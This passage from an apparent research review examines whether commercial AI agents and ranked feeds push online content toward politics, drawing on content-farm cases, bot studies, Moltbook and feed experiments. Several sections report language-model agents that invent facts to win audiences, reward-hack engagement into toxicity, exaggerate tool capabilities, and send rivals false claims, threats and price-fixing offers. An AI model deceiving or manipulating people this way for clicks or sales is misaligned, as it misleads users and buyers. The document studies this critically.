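3. Ask ChatGPT for a thumbnail picture.

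Nobody in this process has to read English or hold an opinion. The man said he hadn't looked at what the videos said: "I just knew that I was getting views." The Bureau of Investigative Journalism doubts he was quite so ignorant, because the pictures made the subject fairly obvious. Even if he knew, his account shows how an operator can end up with anti-Muslim videos by following the view counts.

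A language-model agent could carry out all three steps by itself. The man still used some judgement, and he deleted many of the posts after a reporter explained what they said.

### Ghost creators in the United States

*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a similar business on YouTube. About a dozen channels showed apparently ordinary Americans and Canadians complaining to the camera about Democratic politicians such as New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Several were actors or freelance presenters reading scripts that a language model seems to have written or helped to write. The videos had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments.

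Tani traced the channels to Virelox, a company whose founder had earlier promoted apps with the same method and called the presenters "ghost creators". One of its job advertisements offered hosts $26 per video. If advertising brought in $2 per 1,000 views, a video would cover that fee after 13,000 views, and one with 250,000 views would bring in $500. A company with costs this low can afford many unsuccessful videos, and it can make more like the ones that succeed.

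A presenter called "Felmon" first appeared on a channel that attacked Donald Trump. The channel stopped posting in May, when fewer of its videos were doing well, and a few weeks later he appeared on a pro-Trump channel with daily videos about the failings of Democrats. An operator who cared only about views would behave this way, but this is a single case, and Virelox denies any connection with the second channel.

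The founder's motive is now in dispute. After YouTube terminated 20 channels following the report, he claimed that he had a political cause and had exposed "hypocritical socialists", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). An internal dashboard did label the channels "anti-Dem", which could describe either a political mission or a market segment. His earlier ventures, in stock tips and app promotion, suggest that his main motive was money. If he is telling the truth about his politics, though, the channels weren't commercial agents in this report's sense.

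Both explanations could be true, and the audience figures don't help to choose between them. About 80% of one channel's viewers were over 55, most of them over 65. The FMOs of 2020 and the Sri Lankan pages also reached or targeted older people. This might be because older users are more easily misled, because they watch more political material, or because operators copy one another's methods.

### Spam bots

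Cases like these depend on people to choose subjects, hire presenters or at least paste text from one program into another. Spam bots need less human attention, and researchers have studied them mainly on Twitter.

*Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski et al., 2018) compared tweets about vaccines from 2014 to 2017 by ordinary users and several kinds of suspicious account, including "content polluters", which spread malware and unsolicited commercial messages. The content polluters tweeted about vaccines more often than ordinary users did, and more of their tweets opposed vaccination. Russian trolls, which had a political purpose, posted on both sides. Broniatowski and colleagues suggested that the content polluters might be using anti-vaccine claims to get people to click on advertisements or malicious links.

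That would make the vaccine posts a political side effect of spam, but the study counted what the accounts posted, not how many people saw it. Later research partly supports the finding about volume. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao et al., 2018) found that likely bots were 6% of the accounts sharing articles from low-credibility sources but produced 31% of the tweets linking to them. It didn't separate commercial bots from political ones.

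Typical American Twitter users may see little vaccine content from bots. *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information* (Dunn et al., 2020) examined what 53,188 active American users could have seen from 2017 to 2019, based on the accounts they followed. The median user had 757 potential exposures to tweets about vaccines, of which 27 were critical of vaccination and none came from a bot. Only 2.1% of users had retweeted a bot's vaccine content.

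The findings are compatible, because a bot can post constantly and have almost no followers. The same was true of many networks in Appel and colleagues' data, where posting a lot had little effect unless real people shared the posts. All three Twitter studies rely on error-prone methods of identifying bots and describe a period before language models could write a convincing post.

Newer automated accounts can attract a much larger audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network in which software seems to have produced the scripts, pictures, narration, thumbnails and descriptions. At least one channel accidentally published a chatbot's framing text, which suggests that nobody had checked it. The channels ranged from 13 subscribers to more than a million.

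This network is closer to a population of language-model agents than any of the others, and it also had a larger audience. Its nearly two billion views are about 17 times what the 36 FMOs had on Facebook in 2020, although YouTube and Facebook count views differently. Researchers can't calculate an equivalent of the 0.3% figure without knowing how much other war coverage the same people watched, and only YouTube has that data.

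## What do language-model agents do when they compete for attention or sales?

Pages such as Britain Today still need a person to run them. Researchers have studied language-model agents that do more of the work themselves, in simulated contests for an audience, in markets, and on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents. This evidence is more relevant to fully automated commercial agents, but much less of it concerns politics.

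### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, are small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters each.

Training had three steps:

1. The model reads a source text and writes two messages about it. The sources were Amazon descriptions of electronics, biographies of American congressional candidates, and news articles.
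2. Twenty simulated people read both messages, write down their thoughts and choose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays all of them.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write messages like the majority's choice.

El and Zou compared two versions of the last step. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the winning message, while text feedback also trains the model to predict what each simulated person thought. Both reduce a quantity called the loss:

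loss = −log P(winning message) − λ[log P(thoughts₁) + … + log P(thoughts₂₀)]

P is the probability that the model gives to a text, so the loss falls as the winning message becomes more probable. λ is 0 for rejection fine-tuning and 1 for text feedback. The process resembles the bakery's agent keeping the posts that earn clicks, except that training changes the model. A training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so a small marketing company could afford it.

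All the models had instructions to stick to their source. The instruction for social media was to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the messages. It flagged sales pitches that it judged likely to be unfair or deceptive, and campaign speeches that used populist phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". It also flagged speeches and social media posts that contained disinformation, defined as any number that wasn't in the source, and posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts. The table gives the percentage of messages flagged for each problem.

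| Test | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
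| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, but from low levels. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. That is an increase of 188.6%, or about 32 more posts in 1,024. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57.1%, or only about five more pitches.

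Llama's rate of disinformation (invented numbers) on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, although its posts became more popular with the simulated users. Llama still invented numbers more often than Qwen, even though Qwen's rate had risen.

### Checking the headline figures

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a "6.3% increase in sales" alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The simulation involved no purchases, and the 6.3% means that the trained model won about 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one, 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The sales and deception figures also appear to come from different training methods, and the paired election figures from different models.

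| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm from the model and method behind the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 points (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 14.0% more deception (Llama, text feedback) | 5.7% more deception |
| Elections | 4.9 points (Llama, text feedback) | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism |
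| Social media | 7.5 points (Qwen, text feedback) | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement (Qwen, text feedback) | The same |

Pairing the figures correctly cuts the reported rise in deceptive marketing by more than half. In elections, it makes the reported rise in disinformation slightly larger and the rise in populism smaller. The harms still increase alongside the gains. El and Zou kept the original pairs in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

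The 188.6% increase also depends heavily on the starting rate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. After training with text feedback, Qwen again included numbers not in the source in 4.79% of its posts, but the untrained model had started at 2.70% instead of 1.66%, so the increase was 77.4%. The untrained model's instructions don't mention the audience, so the difference between the two starting rates is probably chance.

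Other results changed more with the second audience. Averaged over both models and both training methods, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but disinformation in campaign speeches didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The findings on populism and misrepresentation are therefore the most robust. The standard deviations in the paper come from running the grader three times on the same messages, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if El and Zou retrained the models.

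### What the audience, the grader and the human test can establish

Most members of the main simulated audience were fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. They saw only the two competing messages and not the source, so an invented detail could make a message more attractive with no risk that they would discover it was invented. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognize invented claims and punish them. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) warns more generally that researchers can't assume language-model agents respond to social media for the same reasons people do.

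El and Zou tested whether real people agreed with the simulated ones by showing human participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and the other by Llama after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate in the simulation. A preference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the choices were independent, but they weren't fully independent because they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs.

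This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can make sales copy more appealing to real ones. It doesn't show that people reward deception, because the grader found misrepresentation in 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, so only about one of the 49 in the human test probably contained any. There was no human test of the campaign speeches or social media posts.

Deception can explain very little of the gain in sales. With text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose by 0.3 points and its win rate by 5.9. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the other 5.6 points must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. In Qwen's social media posts, extra disinformation could explain at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain. Unless the grader missed a lot of deception, an operator could discard the offending messages and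 keep much of the benefit.

The grader's definitions are also narrow. A post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78, counted as disinformation. A correct number from the model's own knowledge would also count, but a false accusation with no number in it would not. Human annotators checked 20 messages for each test and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. A sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3%, which is as high as several of the rates in the table.

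A more basic limitation is that the experiment didn't test whether commercial agents have political side effects. The campaign agents became more populist, but their goal was to win votes, which is political rather than commercial. The social media agents were commercial, since their only goal was to get likes. One of the two became less accurate, but El and Zou didn't test the agents' posts for populism, hostility or a drift towards politics.

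Companies may also treat political uses differently from others. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safety checks rejected the campaign speeches but allowed the sales pitches and social media posts.

### Learning from earlier posts

An agent can also adapt to its audience without any training, by reading how its earlier posts did. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets became more toxic as well. "Reward hacking" means raising a score in a way the operator doesn't want, and "in-context" means that the model does so using only the text it is given.

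This is probably closer to how a small business would use an agent. The bakery's owner might well paste last week's figures into a model's instructions but is unlikely to retrain the model.

A more recent test gives mixed support. *LCO* (2026), which proposes a way to prevent such behaviour, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 refine tweets for engagement. Without a safeguard, toxicity rose in 50–80% of runs, depending on the model. Random drift would also raise toxicity in about half of runs, so only the upper end of that range suggests a real effect. All four models are now old, and a toxic tweet may not be political.

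### Persuasion and selling by newer models

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect than El and Zou did. They used records of trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor. It had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant was guilty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward was

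reward = juror's final probability of guilt − juror's initial probability of guilt

The 8-billion-parameter prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's initial 10% probability by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't practised.

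Invented claims are easier to identify here than in a social media post because the evidence list is fixed. But the same model played the juror and counted the inventions, so it may have missed some of the claims that fooled it. Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with greater persuasion, and the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest success.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their invented claims were true. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising that the claims were false, which suggests that some were mistakes rather than lies. This kind of training also does not always increase deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 training steps, half as many as Wei and colleagues used.

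Training isn't necessary for exaggeration either. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied five commercial models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model ran agents that wrote descriptions of real software tools for collecting data from Amazon or Instagram. Other agents read the descriptions and chose among ten tools to answer each question. The researchers knew from earlier tests which tools could answer it.

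The seller agents could see their own tool's output, their rivals' tool descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Their only instruction was to get chosen more often. They rewrote their descriptions up to 19 times.

Under every model, the sellers began claiming that their tools returned information the tools mostly didn't provide. On Amazon, the original descriptions averaged 0.4 such claims, which rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models and to 5.6 under Gemini. Mild exaggeration did buyers little harm and sometimes helped them, because the longer feature lists made good tools easier to distinguish.

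But Gemini's sellers also copied the most popular descriptions. In one round, six of the ten tools' descriptions opened with the same sentence. The buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly took whichever came first in the list. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. A database of sellers' contact details, which couldn't answer any of the questions, won customers only when its agent described it as a tool for collecting product data.

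This resembles what might happen in a feed if every agent copied the week's most popular post. A forecast based only on incentives would miss the differences between models, because all five had the same incentive but only one ruined the market. It would also miss the effect of how the instructions were worded. When Tang and colleagues added a sentence asking Gemini's sellers to claim only what their tools returned, the exaggeration became mild. When they added that revenue depended entirely on being chosen, it got worse.

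Competing agents also mislead one another in private. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses in 20 simulations, each covering a year. The agents used 13 leading models. Their instructions were to make a profit and didn't mention honesty.

About 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. False claims made up about two-thirds of these. More capable models, measured by how much they earned when running a business alone, behaved no better or worse.

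Many of the false claims may have been careless. The main grader found no confirmed intention to mislead in the 131 emails that contained false claims and had a record of the agent's reasoning. Those records were only summaries, so they may have left out some signs of intent. All 137 false claims about payments concerned facts the agents could check, and for 73% of them the agent had looked at its bank records within the previous simulated day.

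The odds of an agent sending a rival a misleading email were also 1.65 times as high if that rival had recently sent it one. Li and colleagues don't claim that the received emails caused this, but if they did, bad behaviour could spread through a population of agents that would each behave well alone. However, misleading emails became less common over the simulated year.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 and looks much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities for particular subjects. The usual participant is an agent that a person has set up on a computer. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a list of tasks from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026).

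The number of registered agents overstates the site's size. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2.6 million on 12 February, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 accounts that posted anything between 27 January and 9 March.

**Promotion and spam.** Moltbook doesn't pay agents to take part, but some operators clearly saw a chance to make money. Li, Ma and colleagues list market activity among the main themes of the first few days. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, in which they found 12,470 different addresses for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. They confirmed transactions for 3,529 of them. People can send money to an address, but its presence doesn't show that the post was promoting a token (a tradable digital asset), and some of these addresses may have been examples or accidental leaks.

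In Moltbook's data, 10.0% of posts were marked as spam, compared with 1.1% of comments. Some of the spam came in bursts, including one of about 5,000 posts in a minute. 10a Labs traced that burst to one of two coordinated campaigns, so a few operators probably caused it. The burst is therefore poor evidence for an aggregate effect.

Political persuasion was rare on Moltbook. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify 673,127 posts. It labelled 2.5% of the posts as political and 42% of those (1.0% of all posts) as propaganda, meaning they used rhetorical techniques, such as slogans or appeals to fear, to push people towards an agenda. Human experts agreed fairly well with the labels.

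10a Labs classed a much higher share of posts, 12.88%, as manipulative, but this figure covers all subjects and includes flattery and hostility towards humans. 10a Labs warns that the category may be too broad.

Fifty of the 93,714 agents wrote 49% of the political propaganda. (The abstract's statement that 4% of agents wrote 51% of it appears to refer only to the 1,402 agents that posted any.) This is the opposite of the bakery example, where no agent matters much. The concentration looks more like the work of a few people with an agenda than a side effect of selling things, since whoever sets up an agent decides what it talks about. A few of these operators might still have been using politics as a lure, but the posts alone don't show whether they were.

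Other agents mostly ignored the message of political propaganda posts. Of the comments under these posts, 69% were neither political nor propaganda. Only 6.6% were political propaganda themselves, though this was higher than the 2.1% under ordinary posts.

The agents hardly talked to one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and in 85.6% of conversations none of the replies was itself answered. The first comment typically arrived within a minute, but 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

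The agents' task list explains much of this behaviour. When Moltbook imposed a hard limit on posting, the agents changed their behaviour at once. Advice to stay on topic or upvote good posts had no effect until Moltbook added it to the list as a step. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a sentence about accuracy restrained Gemini's sellers, because that sentence was part of the instruction they were carrying out. A shop owner who puts "avoid politics" in a separate style guide may get a worse result than one who makes it a step in the agent's routine.

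### How much of Moltbook did people write?

People can post through agent accounts, and 10a Labs cites investigations that found a lot of human writing in the feed. It also cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence, which could mean anything from writing every post to only choosing the agent's personality. Jose and colleagues add that one person may control many agents.

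In March, Moltbook redesigned the list of tasks in its instructions, and the number of posts per day then fell by half. This suggests that software ran many of the accounts, because people typing posts by hand would have had no reason to follow the new list. But the drop doesn't show which posts were automatic, and an account that usually followed the list could still post a message its owner wrote.

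The uncertainty matters more for the political propaganda than for the lack of conversation. The propaganda came from so few accounts that a handful of people could have written most of it. The lack of conversation appears across more than a million posts, so a few people posing as agents are unlikely to explain it.

### From agents to human politics

Moltbook shows that a large population of agents can fill a site with material quickly, and that a change to shared instructions can alter the behaviour of thousands of accounts at once. But it is a poor test of whether competition for attention makes agents political. The agents earned nothing from popular posts and had no lasting memory of what had worked, so they could not keep doing whatever earned most. They also gave one another little useful feedback, and 97.3% of the comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected received no upvotes.

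Agents also seem to engage with different content than people do. 10a Labs reports that Moltbook posts about philosophy and identity drew far more engagement on average than technical ones. An agent that learned from this audience would probably write about machine consciousness rather than immigration. By contrast, the audits of X and TikTok found that ranking systems serving people promote anger and attacks on political opponents.

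Direct conflict made up just 0.01% of the relations between comments and posts on Moltbook. Simulations are also biased towards calm, since *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that discussions among language models with safety training often drift towards consensus, unlike discussions on the human platforms being simulated. This calm among agents is not very reassuring, because the same agents might write much angrier posts if human readers rewarded them for it.

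A better test would combine features that these studies examined separately. Researchers could give agents running on several current models an ordinary subject, such as bread or gardening, show their posts to real readers, and tell only some of the agents how many clicks each post got. If the agents that saw the clicks gradually wrote more about political topics, such as the mayor, and the others did not, that would be direct evidence of a political side effect.

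## Does this exposure change what people think or how they argue?

A political post can get thousands of clicks without changing anyone's mind. Most of the evidence on whether feeds change minds comes from experiments on human users of Facebook, Instagram and X. The commercial agent in these experiments is usually the platform's ranking system, so the results don't show how bots or content farms in particular affect their readers.

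### Switching the ranked feed off

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move a sample of Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 American election campaign. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Over three months, their affective polarisation, views on issues and political knowledge didn't change significantly.

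Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which slightly reduced their knowledge of the news but didn't detectably change their opinions. The other showed people about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which studied 23,377 users, this had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims.

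A finding of "no measurable effect" does not rule out a small one. Cunningham (2023) points out that the 95% confidence intervals for affective polarisation (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) extended about 0.03 standard deviations in each direction. Cunningham also cites a rise in American affective polarisation of about 25 degrees, or 1.08 standard deviations, on a scale based on 100-degree ratings of the parties. At that rate, 0.03 standard deviations is roughly 0.7 degrees.

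Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes Guess and colleagues as concluding that their findings "rule out even modest effects". That seems fair for this change to the feed over this period. But the chronological feed changed several things at once, and their effects could cancel out. Seeing less incivility might make people like their opponents more, while seeing more politics might make people like their opponents less.

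### Switching it on

People in the Meta experiments were already using the ranked feed, so the results can't show how it affected them when they first got it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, without X's help, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

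Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of attitudes to policy and current events (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the ranked feed off moved the same index by only 0.02, which could easily be chance. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

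The average answers in each group show the pattern more clearly:

| Feed during the experiment | Prioritises Republican issues | Finds investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Switched from chronological to ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked throughout | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Switched from ranked to chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

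The group that stayed on the chronological feed differed from the others. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, the second group looked much like people who had been using it all along. That comparison isn't randomized, because people had originally chosen their own feed settings. Only the comparisons between the first two rows and between the last two rows are randomized.

Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed. The political result may also reflect X more than engagement-based feeds in general. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, and it is unclear whether X's tilt towards conservative posts was a side effect or Elon Musk's choice.

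### Do new follows explain the difference?

Gauthier and colleagues think the ranked feed still affects what people see after they turn it off. It shows them posts by strangers, including conservative activists, and some people start following those accounts. The chronological feed then shows them posts from those accounts.

Their data support much of this. Among people whose follows the researchers could check, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. At the end of the experiment, the researchers also recorded what a smaller group would see in the chronological feed. It contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who hadn't, a difference that didn't exist at the start. People who switched the ranked feed off mostly kept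 the accounts they already followed.

Using the ranked feed therefore changes what people later see in the chronological one. The experiment doesn't show that this change keeps their opinions in place, because nobody in it switched the ranked feed on and then off again. A direct test would put chronological users on the ranked feed for seven weeks, return them to the chronological feed and survey them a third time. Hiding the newly followed accounts from half of them could show whether the follows mattered.

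Without that test, it remains possible that the opinions lasted by themselves. Someone who has read for two years that the investigations of Trump are a plot may go on believing it after the posts stop. The four rows of figures would then be the same even if nobody had followed a new account.

The two groups of users may also have differed to begin with. The ranked feed is the default, so chronological users had chosen to switch it off. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The result held after the data were reweighted to remove these differences, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that they couldn't rule out hidden ones, such as a stronger desire for control.

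Chance is a less convincing explanation for the asymmetry. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, it would have moved the index about 0.12 standard deviations to the left. Instead, the estimated shift was 0.02 to the right. The gap of 0.14 is nearly three times its standard error, the amount such a gap would typically vary by chance.

If the researchers are right about follows, the Meta experiments are weak evidence of what ranked feeds have done over the years. But their explanation doesn't show that Facebook's ranked feed had a similar effect when people first encountered it. Also, only about 14% of what the Facebook control group saw was political, compared with nearly half of the posts Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X.

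### Hostile posts and feelings about opponents

Changing the whole feed alters hostile posts along with entertainment, news and everything else. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of hostile political posts only. A language model checked political posts on X for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and distrust of other people, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment began.

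The resulting changes in warmth towards the other party were a little over two degrees in each direction after a week, but these estimates are imprecise. The confidence intervals ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for people who saw fewer hostile posts and from 0.17 to 4.79 for those who saw more, so either effect could be tiny or about twice the estimate. Each estimate is equivalent to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. On Cunningham's scale, two degrees is a little under 0.1 standard deviations, roughly three times the limit from the Meta experiments.

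The two effects were about the same size, even though reducing exposure meant cutting hostile posts by 91% and increasing it meant raising them by only 23%. The intervals are wide, so the true effects may be quite different in size. The extra posts also all agreed with the participant's politics, which may make them particularly likely to stir up dislike of the other side.

That might also explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation. Their participants saw whatever X's ranking chose, including posts attacking their own side. The study's index combined feelings about the parties with party allegiance, which rarely changes in seven weeks. The studies also took place in different years, and Piccardi and colleagues ran theirs during a presidential campaign.

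Hostile posts made people angrier at the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger fell by about five points among those who saw fewer of these posts and rose by about five among those who saw more. The researchers detected no effect on emotions in the survey at the end. They asked about feelings towards the other party only once after the experiment, shortly after it finished, so it is unclear how long the change in those feelings lasted. Most participants hadn't noticed any change to their feeds, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

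In an exploratory analysis from the same experiment, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A commercial agent learning from these users could learn to write about the mayor's parking plan, but not necessarily to insult the mayor. But some audits find more anger in ranked feeds, so whether hostility increases engagement probably depends on how a platform uses reactions to decide how widely to show a post.

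### How people argued after ChatGPT's release

Language models may affect the tone of debate even where nobody uses them to sell anything. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. The posters were ordinary users, some of whom may have had help from ChatGPT, and the researchers removed known moderation bots. They concluded that ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 made political comments more ideologically divided but less hostile.

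They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with speeches in Congress. "Gun violence", for example, is more common in Democrats' speeches and "illegal immigrants" in Republicans'. They then compared the change after 30 November 2022 with the change after the same date in 2021:

effect = (after − before, 2022) − (after − before, 2021)

This is a difference-in-differences design. The earlier year is supposed to show what would have happened without ChatGPT, including any usual winter change in how people talk about politics. The design fails if something unusual happened in the earlier year, and the published figures suggest that something did.

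| Authors | Change in slant, 2021 | Change in slant, 2022 | Estimated effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither liberals nor conservatives moved much after ChatGPT appeared. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from 2021, when both groups moved towards the centre. This is probably regression to the mean, in which unusual scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers classed people as liberal or conservative using their comments from June through November 2021, and the last three of those months were also the "before" period for the comparison year.

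Suppose someone with no particular slant writes ten comments in the months used for sorting, and one happens to mention gun violence. That person counts as liberal-leaning. Their next ten comments will probably be neutral, so they will seem to have moved to the right. This doesn't happen in 2022, because both the "before" and "after" periods fall outside the sorting months.

Other results also fit regression to the mean. The estimated effect was about four times as large among people who commented rarely, whose average scores would be noisier. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that these people relied on ChatGPT. The effect was larger still among people whose original scores were the most extreme. As a check, the researchers moved the supposed release date back a year and got an effect of almost the same size in the opposite direction. They treat this as evidence against an existing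 trend towards polarisation, but regression to the mean would produce it too.

The decline in hostility is more believable because it happened in 2022 and not in 2021. It was small, at about 0.004, or about 3% of the scale's standard deviation of 0.121. It could be due to the midterm elections of 8 November 2022 rather than ChatGPT, because the months before ChatGPT's release included a heated campaign and the months after it didn't. The researchers checked whether the election could explain the change in slant, but not the decline in hostility.

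The researchers also argue that comments written with a language model echo the views of the post they answer, which would reinforce agreement among allies. This argument depends on identifying those comments, but the detector they used gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human, although three of the study's four three-month periods came before ChatGPT existed. They labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, which must have included a lot of ordinary human writing.

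The study therefore doesn't establish that ChatGPT pushed political comments further apart, and it provides only weak evidence that ChatGPT made them more polite. Wang and colleagues caution that a change in what people write doesn't show a change in what they believe.

### Wrong ideas about other people

Feeds could also change what people think their opponents are like. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of research, suggests that digital media may increase perceived polarisation rather than actual polarisation.

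Suppose a party has 1,000 supporters in a town, and 50 of them regularly insult their opponents online. Insults get replies, so the ranking system promotes them, and half of the posts a typical resident sees from the party's supporters come from those 50 people. A resident who treats the feed as a fair sample will think that half of the party's supporters are abusive, when the real figure is 5%.

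This exposure can affect a debate without changing anyone's political views. A resident who expects rudeness may stop going to council meetings or become ruder. If that expectation is mistaken, commercial agents could make the error worse by adding fake supporters, as when a company hires actors to pose as angry citizens on YouTube.

Consistent with this, Milli and colleagues found in a 2023 study of Twitter that participants felt better about their own side and worse about the other after reading tweets from the engagement-based feed than after reading tweets from the chronological feed. But the researchers asked how participants felt after each tweet, not what they believed most of their opponents thought, and didn't measure whether the effect lasted.

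Suspicion of bots could also distort people's picture of public opinion, because partisans may be quicker to dismiss a post as automated when they disagree with it. Suppose 100 people write in favour of the parking plan and 100 against, and bots add ten posts to each side. A supporter who dismisses five posts on his own side and 40 on the other would see 105 apparent supporters and 70 apparent opponents, although the two sides are equal.

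The bots in this example can make the accusation plausible without persuading anyone, as long as they are common enough. Publicity about commercial bots could therefore have its own political side effect, by giving people an excuse to ignore opponents who are real people.

### Why experiments on individuals can miss an effect on society

Guess and colleagues changed some people's feeds while the rest of Facebook stayed the same. Milli and colleagues point out that this experiment couldn't capture how the ranked feed influences what gets posted, because both treated and control users were reading posts by politicians, newspapers and page owners who had spent years learning what that feed rewards.

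Munger, a political scientist, argues that this feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. Producers may be chasing approval or just watching the numbers the platform gives them. The Meta experiments looked for changes in individual users, which on this view are one of the less important effects.

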